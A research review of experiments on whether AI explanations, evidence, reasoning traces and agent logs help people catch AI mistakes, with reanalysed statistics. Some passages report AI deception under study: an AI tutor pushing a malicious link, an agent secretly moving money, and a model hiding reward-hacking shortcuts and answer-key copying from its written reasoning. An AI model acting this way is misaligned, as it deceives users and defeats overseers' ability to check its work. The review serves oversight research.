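| Display | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Overall accuracy | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% | 7 |
| AI label | 71% | 17% | 72% | 6 |
| Label and written reasons | 77% | 14% | 74% | 11 |
| Label and highlights | 72% | 15% | 73% | 12 |
| Label, reasons and highlights | 78% | 12% | 75% | 12 |

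Written reasons made people accept more wrong labels (p = 0.004) and reject fewer right ones (p = 0.004). Highlights had no significant effect on either (p = 0.482 and p = 0.134). Neither format significantly changed overall accuracy. Everyone would have done better by copying the AI's labels, which were right 80% of the time.

The first row gives the baseline for measuring over-reliance in the stricter sense. Without seeing the AI's labels, people still answered incorrectly on 53% of the questions the AI got wrong. Compared with that baseline, showing the label alone added about 18 points, and showing the label with written reasons added about 25.

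The written reasons seem to have made people more willing to accept the AI's labels but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Response bias, roughly calculated from the averages, was −0.75 with the label alone and −0.93 with written reasons. Sensitivity was low in both cases (d′ of about 0.4).

People needed only about seven seconds to judge a response without AI, so an explanation could save them little effort, and both the written reasons and the highlights made them slower. This fits the cost-benefit account, which predicts that such explanations will not help. Persuasion better explains why people accepted more mistakes, since the written reasons gave arguments for the label while the highlights only marked parts of the response.

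The effect of written reasons is small and based on few mistakes. Each person saw only four wrong labels per display, so a rise from 71% to 77% is about one more answer for every four people. Three of the four wrong labels marked good praise as bad, so the result is mostly about people accepting unfair criticism of a tutor.

The trained tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than the people from Prolific, but they also rejected more right ones and were less accurate overall (71% against 75%). They were more sceptical, but no better at judging praise without AI.

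## Fact-checking chatbot sentences with nine kinds of AI help

If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help only when people can use them to verify an answer, fact-checkers should do better with quotations from sources than with arguments for the AI's verdict.

### Wikipedia passages or ChatGPT's explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people from Prolific to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims were based on Wikipedia and written by people trying to fool others.

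The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. One saw only the claim. Another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, nearly 1,900 words in all. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims, and a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. A fourth saw two ChatGPT arguments, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. The fifth saw the paragraphs and the explanation.

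| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged 73% of claims correctly with the passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

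When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where a man had died and where his grave was, then gave details that supported it. The model was GPT-3.5, from 2023, and newer models presumably contradict themselves less, which would leave readers with fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

Seeing arguments for both sides made people more accurate where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong (p = 0.009) and less accurate where it was right (p = 0.008). ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a falsehood. For example, it supported a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins by stating that he did, although he ranked fifth.

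Adding the explanation to the passages seems mainly to have made people more likely to agree with ChatGPT. By a rough calculation from the averages, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.9 with or without the explanation, while response bias is −0.35 without it and −0.65 with it. These figures are imprecise because each group made only about 70 judgments on claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

A more recent experiment was more reassuring. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), evidence mattered most to people who checked facts with an AI system, whether or not they also saw explanations. According to a summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The two results may be compatible, because adding ChatGPT's explanation in the earlier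 study also revealed its verdict, whereas people in the later one saw the AI's output either way. Some of the harm in the earlier study may therefore have come from the verdict.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated the AI's verdict from its evidence and argument. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

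The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check sentences in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence about each claim.
3. Select quotations from the results.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of usable runs with that verdict became its confidence. If 24 of 40 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 60% confidence.

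The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual Prolific participants, who could search the web themselves, were right about 75.1%, and a majority vote among them was right about 80.6%. People could still help if they did better than the AI on the sentences that were hard for it. The researchers therefore used confidence-based routing, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sending the other 280 sentences to people. Unlike Jabbour and colleagues' system for withholding predictions, this method relies only on the AI's confidence.

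On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people's majority vote 71.3%. The effect on the whole set is the share of sentences routed, multiplied by people's advantage on them:

87.7% + (280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%.

The gain over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012). The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates the gain a little, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

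Routing does not catch the mistakes the AI makes confidently. Based on the published percentages, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people saw. No one checked the other 125, so the system as a whole could catch at most 47% of the mistakes, however good the overseers were.

### Nine displays for the hard cases

The researchers next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found difficult. They ran ten experiments with separate groups of participants, one without help and nine with different displays. The displays drew on five kinds of information:

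- search results, with links and short extracts;
- quoted evidence, which the checker had selected word for word from those results;
- reasoning about each claim, with citations;
- the verdict;
- confidence, shown as a label and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".

A ninth display, the debate, showed two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. It did not include confidence scores. All the displays carried a warning that the information could be misleading.

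These are the results for individual participants on the 280 routed sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from people without help:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
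| Reasoning or confidence without a verdict (two displays) | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower | No clear change |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

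The paper gives overall accuracy without help as 69.3% in a figure caption but 67.3% in the statistical appendix and a later comparison. The lower figure is almost certainly correct. Unaided accuracy was 71.3% on the 60.5% of sentences where the AI was right and 61.5% on the rest, and 0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% comes to 67.4%. Quoted evidence therefore raised accuracy by six points, not four. The paper does not state the 45% in the table, which comes from the same kind of calculation.

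When the AI was wrong about a sentence, people without help judged the sentence correctly 61.5% of the time. Showing them the AI's reasoning and a verdict cut this to about 45% (p < 0.001), so this help led people to accept mistakes they would otherwise have caught. Quoted evidence improved accuracy where the AI was right (p = 0.009) and did not measurably reduce it where the AI was wrong.

Treating a judgment that matches the AI's verdict as an acceptance gives a rough signal detection analysis:

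| What people saw | Sensitivity, d′ | Response bias, c |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 1.17 | −0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 0.95 | −0.60 |

Quoted evidence mostly improved people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Adding reasoning and a verdict removed most of that improvement and made people agree with the AI much more often.

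This makes it hard to attribute the harm to the verdict or the reasoning alone. Where the AI was wrong, people who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse, and so did people who saw displays without a verdict, but none of these differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was just above 0.054). The harm was clear only when people saw the verdict with support for it, either reasoning or a confidence score.

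The benefit is less well supported than the harm. Of the nine displays, only quoted evidence significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and that result was not corrected for multiple comparisons. If none of the displays had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong could be almost one in five. In direct comparisons, quoted evidence beat only the debate (p = 0.003) and the verdict with confidence (p = 0.043).

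The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects in the first table stayed the same, showing reasoning and a verdict would give higher overall accuracy than showing quoted evidence whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 87.7% of the full set, so a designer who tested displays on that set and judged them by accuracy could easily choose the one that was worst for catching mistakes. Routing changes which display is best because it leaves people with the cases where the AI is least reliable.

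Paying people more did not fix the problem. In separate experiments, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who reached 80% accuracy. With the bonus, people without help did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%, p = 0.049). But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than those without help (p < 0.001). Larger rewards had reduced over-reliance in the mazes, where anyone who made the effort could find the exit. A sentence about vitamin C may be harder to settle, and someone convinced by the AI's argument has little reason to keep checking.

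The bonus experiments also cast some doubt on the benefit of quoted evidence. Among people with the bonus, accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without help, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.348).

Haste alone is unlikely to explain the over-reliance, because people took longer with every display than without help. They may have spent the time reading the AI's argument instead of searching for themselves. People who saw search results alone took the longest and gained almost nothing, so the checker's selection of quotations seems to have helped.

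The debate did not cause over-reliance, but it also did not help when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored it because it was twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the two sides never replied to each other. They note that in other experiments, debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not. In this experiment, participants could search the web themselves.

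### Help for more practised raters

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for majority votes, so the researchers repeated the quoted-evidence experiment with more people. When the new majority votes decided the routed sentences, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time, significantly more often than either the AI alone (87.7%) or the earlier combination with unaided people (89.3%). It made about 69 fewer mistakes than the AI alone across 1,918 sentences.

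It is unclear how much of this came from the evidence. A combined accuracy of 91.3% implies that the majority votes were right on about 85% of the routed sentences, compared with 73.3% for individuals with the same display. Voting explains some of that difference. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may also have raised the result, since everyone who had taken part before could join the experiment. The unaided people in the comparison had worked in the first wave, when most were presumably newer to the task.

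A third wave made a fairer comparison. It tested unaided work and three of the displays in the same period, with people who could have taken part in earlier waves or in other teams' fact-checking tasks. Individual accuracy without help on the routed sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly higher than the newer raters had reached with quoted evidence. These are the results after routing, with majority votes:

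| What practised raters saw | Accuracy of the combined system |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Following an AI that is right 60.5% of the time can lower accuracy more for people who are right 74% of the time than for people who are right 67% of the time.

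Jain and colleagues conclude that designers will have to keep adapting the help they give as people and AI systems improve. That seems sensible, but the experiments do not show that practice caused the change. The researchers did not randomly assign people to more or less practice, so the change may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Either way, a display that helps newcomers in testing may be useless or harmful for the people who actually do the job.

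### Two candidate answers on harder questions

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also directed a test of routing on a wider range of tasks. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on general knowledge, science, long stories and possible deception by an AI. The AI in the test was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The 420 people who worked without the researchers' help were lay participants from Prolific, who could use the web and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

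Routing improved accuracy very little here. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, people's majority vote 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The combination got about four more questions right than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to detect that difference reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones those were.

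Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on the questions about which the AI was least confident. In the first, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, 59 people worked on questions that the AI had split into smaller tasks. These are the results for the 122 questions in the test:

| Individual accuracy | AI's own answer right (46 questions) | AI's own answer wrong (76 questions) | All |
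|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Split questions | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Showing people two answers helped significantly only when the AI's own answer was right (p = 0.006, compared with p = 0.213 when it was wrong). When the AI's own answer was wrong, the second answer could still be right, but people tended to favour the first one they saw.

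Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance. When the AI's own answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. But their accuracy on those questions rose slightly, so on average the suggestions did not replace correct answers with wrong ones, whereas showing reasoning and a verdict did in the DeepMind study. The simplest reading is that suggestions help when one of them is right and people can recognise it, which they can't do when both are wrong.

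The suggestions did some harm that the average doesn't show. Xu and colleagues found 15 questions on which both suggestions were wrong and the majority switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Eight of these were factual questions that people could look up on the web, the type closest to DeepMind's task. On the 20 questions of this type in the test, majority accuracy fell from 45% to 30%, a difference of only three questions. But the suggestions helped with long stories, where people learned from them what to look for in the text.

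### Splitting questions and losing the deception

In the second method, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller tasks and answered them all. It gave a person the tasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. It then combined the answers into a final one.

This worked for some questions that needed a chain of facts. If a question asks who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born, one person can look up the year and the AI can find the winner. Majority accuracy on factual questions rose from 45% to 55%. It also rose on long stories, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people did almost none of the small tasks there, so the gain came from the AI. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from six correct answers out of 12 to one.

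The worst results were on deception. In 17 cases, participants had to read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decide whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. The majority answer was correct in nine cases without help and in 13 with two candidate answers. With split questions, the final answer was wrong in all 17.

This happened because GPT-5-mini split up the topic of the conversation and left out the question about suspicious behaviour. In one case, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten small tasks about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The 14 tasks from this case were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and GPT-5-mini answered all of them with high confidence, so none reached a person.

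This failure shows how an overseer can answer every question correctly and still miss the problem if an AI chooses the questions. It came from one set of instructions, so it doesn't rule out exposing deception by splitting a task. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to ask at each step whether the behaviour fits the stated goal.

Confidence-based routing has a similar weakness with deception. Across 306 such cases, GPT-5-mini's confidence scores were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibrating the scores could not help, because they contained almost no information about which answers were wrong.

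These were also among the cases where people had most to contribute. In the tutoring conversations, people caught attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, such as steering a user towards finding a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed. Xu and colleagues suggest sending each type of case to whichever of the two is better at it, but someone would first have to recognise which type of threat a conversation contained. They noticed this pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards, so it needs testing on new cases.

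## Exam problems with the model's reasoning on show

Participants in the fact-checking experiments could search the web. A search is little help with a hard physics problem, and an overseer who can't solve the problem herself may have only the model's own working to check. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, in a reasoning trace that is often thousands of words long.

### Five displays for hard science problems

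Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge its answer. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates from Prolific, who knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problems.

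Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces anyone can read. Four of the eight were wrong, and each correct judgment earned a bonus of 25 cents. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

- the answer alone;
- the answer and R1's full trace;
- the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users;
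- the answer and a one-sided rationale, for which the researchers told another model to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong;
- the answer and arguments for and against it, also from that other model.

The last two columns below are calculated from the published acceptance rates:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Sensitivity, d′ | Response bias, c |
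|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided rationales are persuasive but not informative, and that only the arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this conclusion about the trace. People caught 46% of the wrong answers with or without the trace, but they accepted many more of the right answers when they saw it. The trace has the highest d′ of the five displays, though its lead over the arguments for and against is negligible.

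The trace seems to have made people more willing to accept answers but also better at telling right ones from wrong ones, and these effects cancelled out on the wrong answers. If d′ had stayed at 0.16, people who accepted 75% of right answers would have accepted about 70% of wrong ones.

The paper's own measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Palod and colleagues write that traces and rationales increased false trust, but it was highest when participants saw no explanation (47.3%) and lower with every other display, including the trace (41.9%). They attribute the high rate without explanations to participants' limited knowledge, but the people who saw explanations came from the same pool.

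The evidence against the one-sided rationale is stronger. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided rationale as with the arguments for and against (p = 0.017). This fits the earlier experiments in which written reasons made people accept more of an AI's mistakes.

None of these differences is well established. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and half of those concerned the same two answers, because four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. Even if all the judgments were independent, each d′ would have a margin of error of about ±0.36. By the same rough calculation, the difference between showing the trace and showing only the answer could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11).

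The evidence that showing people arguments for and against an answer improves their accuracy is no firmer. In the paper's statistical model, people are more accurate with the arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), but in a simpler comparison in the same paper the advantage is 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. An experiment would need roughly 750 judgments of wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true seven-point fall in how often people accept wrong answers.

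If the averages did hold, the best display would again depend on how often the AI is right. People would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes with the trace than with the arguments for and against, but their overall accuracy would be higher with the trace whenever the AI was right more than about half the time.

The arguments against an answer were also rather weak. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer mostly list mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 for a term that equals 1. A reader can learn from them which steps to check, but not whether those steps are wrong.

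### Familiar problems and helpful traces

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they knew it judged 80% of answers correctly when shown only the answer, but only 62% to 64% when also shown the trace or the arguments for and against. For everyone else, accuracy was 10 to 17 percentage points higher with either of these additions than with the answer alone.

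The paper gives only limited evidence that explanations distract people who can check an answer themselves and help people who can't, though that would make sense. It doesn't report how many judgments each percentage is based on, and the 61.5% figure could be as few as 8 out of 13. Also, only people who said they knew the solution had to give their own answer before seeing R1's.

After each judgment, people said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided rationale (83%), which a different model had written afterwards, and least often for R1's actual trace (56.5%). The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts behind them:

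| Display and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Full trace, not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |
| For and against, helpful | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 |
| For and against, not helpful | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 |

People who found a trace helpful accepted almost every answer and caught only 8 of 51 wrong ones, while those who did not find it helpful caught 38 of 49. People shown the arguments for and against, by contrast, distinguished right answers from wrong ones only when they found the arguments helpful.

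One explanation is that a muddled trace is a sign that the answer may be wrong, and that people used this sign when judging answers. If so, tidying up traces could make mistakes harder to catch. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so they may have rated a trace lower because they had already decided that its answer was wrong.

### Making traces easier to read

Raw reasoning traces are hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 25 people rated each of four kinds of reasoning on five-point scales. R1's raw traces scored 3.46 for how well people understood them, compared with 4.55 for summaries. The raw traces scored 4.65 for mental demand, and the summaries scored 2.87.

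In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users examined a reasoning trace that contained errors. Many complained that such traces are too long and repetitive, and several could not connect conclusions to their premises because the model kept revising earlier steps.

Better layouts can help people follow a trace. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned traces into interactive diagrams with summaries that open to show the original text. In a study of 18 people, participants described the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort when they used the diagrams than when they read the raw text. However, the study tested whether people understood the reasoning, and a reader can understand an argument and still miss a mistake in it.

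The tool from *When the Chain Breaks* also marks suspect steps in red. Its automatic checker found 80% of the faulty steps in 13 traces, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty, so a person still has to check each warning. Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it highly for locating errors. One, a mathematics student, used it on a 97-step calculation and traced the wrong answer to a subtraction where the model hadn't borrowed from the thousands column. The study had no comparison group working from plain text, so it can't show how many errors people would have found without the tool.

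### Explanations, links and contradictions

For ordinary explanations of an answer, there is a much larger experiment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. An imaginary AI called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both. The study was preregistered. The d′ and c figures are again calculated from the acceptance rates:

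| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

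Explanations mostly made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones (p = 0.002 for the difference between the two effects), so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones with little change in their overall tendency to accept answers. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

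This happened even though most people ignored the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they didn't, and about 20% if there were no links. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect who chose to. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which would often have contradicted a wrong answer. An AI that cited poor pages would protect readers less from its mistakes.

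Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by a population figure for Brazil of 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). With only three such questions, something else about them could explain the difference, but the result matches the reasons people gave Si and colleagues for rejecting ChatGPT's explanations.

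Questioning the AI may not be much of a safeguard either. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues let 16 people ask ChatGPT as many follow-up questions as they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people still ended up agreeing with it in nine.

### Length, tone and missing steps

Length alone can make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated how likely an AI's answers were to be right. The answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words), or just a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answer.

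Long explanations did not improve discrimination, which is the chance that a person rates a right answer higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' likely mistakes that the explanations left out.

Wording can convey some of the model's internal confidence. People trusted answers less when the text began "I am not sure", and in a simulation, matching such phrases to the model's internal confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the matched phrases did not help people choose better answers, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. This limitation would matter less to an overseer who only has to reject wrong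 answers. The models in these experiments, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old.

To see which flaws readers notice, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a situation, and the model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers asked whether the reasoning contained an error:

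| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they have to work out that a step is missing. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Missing steps were the most common flaw GPT-5.2 found in the unedited reasoning of six models, so the error people are worst at noticing may be the one they encounter most often.

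AI checkers had the same weakness, partly because of how they were instructed. When the researchers gave a checker a list of error types, it caught 79% of missing steps, up from 31% with a general request to find errors, and it raised no more false alarms. Nobody tested whether people would improve as much, though the warning about odd apartments suggests that specific instructions help them too.

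Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used words like "definitely" and "clearly", compared with 50.4% when it used words like "might" and "perhaps". These averages appear to include reasoning with no planted error, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections.

A trace can also become more certain in tone as it goes on. One person using the tool from *When the Chain Breaks* studied R1's answer to a question about baseball statistics. R1 first gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established in later steps without any new evidence. Someone who read only the end of the trace, or a summary that left out the doubt, would not know that R1 had expressed any.

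### Measuring error verifiability

A justification is useful to an overseer if it helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues call this "error verifiability" and measure it as the raters' average accuracy over the four groups of answers described earlier.

Suppose raters who see a justification catch 50% of the wrong answers they had missed without it and 80% of those they had caught. They also accept 70% of the right answers they had rejected and 96% of those they had accepted. The score is the average of these four rates, (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.96) ÷ 4 = 0.74.

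A justification that changed nobody's mind would score 0.5, because raters would still get two of the groups entirely wrong. But a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justification helped, because a rater who makes random mistakes on one answer in five would score about 0.8 just by judging the same answers again. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two justifications than for deciding whether to show one.

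Zhu and colleagues used AI models as raters for most of their work, after finding that the models' judgments agreed moderately well with those of students. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Two small models, Tulu and OLMo, became much more accurate over the course of their training, but their scores changed little. Some of Tulu's wrong answers on school arithmetic problems were deceptive, meaning that they fooled raters who saw them without the justification. The share of these that raters caught when shown the justification fell from 72% to 60% after a training stage that taught Tulu to produce the kind of response people prefer.

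They suggest that this training made bad justifications more fluent. A better model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, since it no longer makes the obvious ones.

Rewriting justifications in simpler language or as numbered steps did not reliably raise the score. Two other methods raised it by 0.02 to 0.09. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten justification marked the doubtful ones. Both methods add information that the original justification lacked, as Theta's links did.

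### Reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer

A reasoning trace can be free of errors and still not report what produced the answer. Training can reward a model for reaching the right answer without requiring its reasoning to say how it got there. Suppose a model finds an answer key among the files it can read, and the key gives B. It could copy that answer and write a sound derivation of B without mentioning the key.

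Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which the correctness of a reasoning trace was only loosely connected to the correctness of its answer. According to Bhambri and colleagues, models can even perform better after training on incorrect traces paired with correct answers. A trace may therefore help a model reach an answer without being the argument it appears to be.

Whether the model used the derivation to reach B may not matter for an exam problem, because if the derivation is valid, B is right either way. It matters a great deal if the overseer wants to know whether the model cheated, because she can't tell from the derivation whether the model used the answer key.

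Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated its improvement. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

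A shortcut that a trace leaves out is harder to notice than the missing steps in the experiment by Park and colleagues. Their participants could see the picture and were asked directly about errors, yet they still overlooked most of the gaps. An overseer reading the derivation of B has no picture to compare it with. To find out whether the model opened the answer key, she would need a record of the files it accessed.

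## Logs of what an AI agent did

An action log lists what an AI agent did, such as the pages it opened, the files it read and the commands it ran, usually with screenshots and summaries. But the model usually writes the summaries itself, and they can be wrong.

Most of an agent's log doesn't help a person check the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 runs by web-browsing agents and marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, and only three of them were needed. The others were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches, scrolling and loading pages.

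### The standard log of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find a web agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that can browse the web, run code and handle files.

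Magentic-UI's log begins with the user's request and a plan. Under each step of the plan, it describes every action in a line or two, and the user can collapse these lines into a short summary. A second panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots, which the user can open by clicking an icon next to an action. The run ends with a final answer and a summary of the process.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. One task was to calculate how much a family with children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

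The most common mistake was in the youth ticket price. In six attempts, the agent could not find this price and estimated it. The answer comes from a simple formula:

saving = 4 × (cost of one day's tickets) − cost of the passes.

If the estimate for one child's ticket is $5 too high, the saving comes out $20 too high, which looks just as plausible as the right answer. Only three of the six people noticed that the agent had used an estimate, and none of those three found the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

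In another task, a participant ordered pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have exposed this mistake. The third task was to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. Five of the ten results were wrong, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section. A log of actions doesn't show steps the agent should have taken but didn't.

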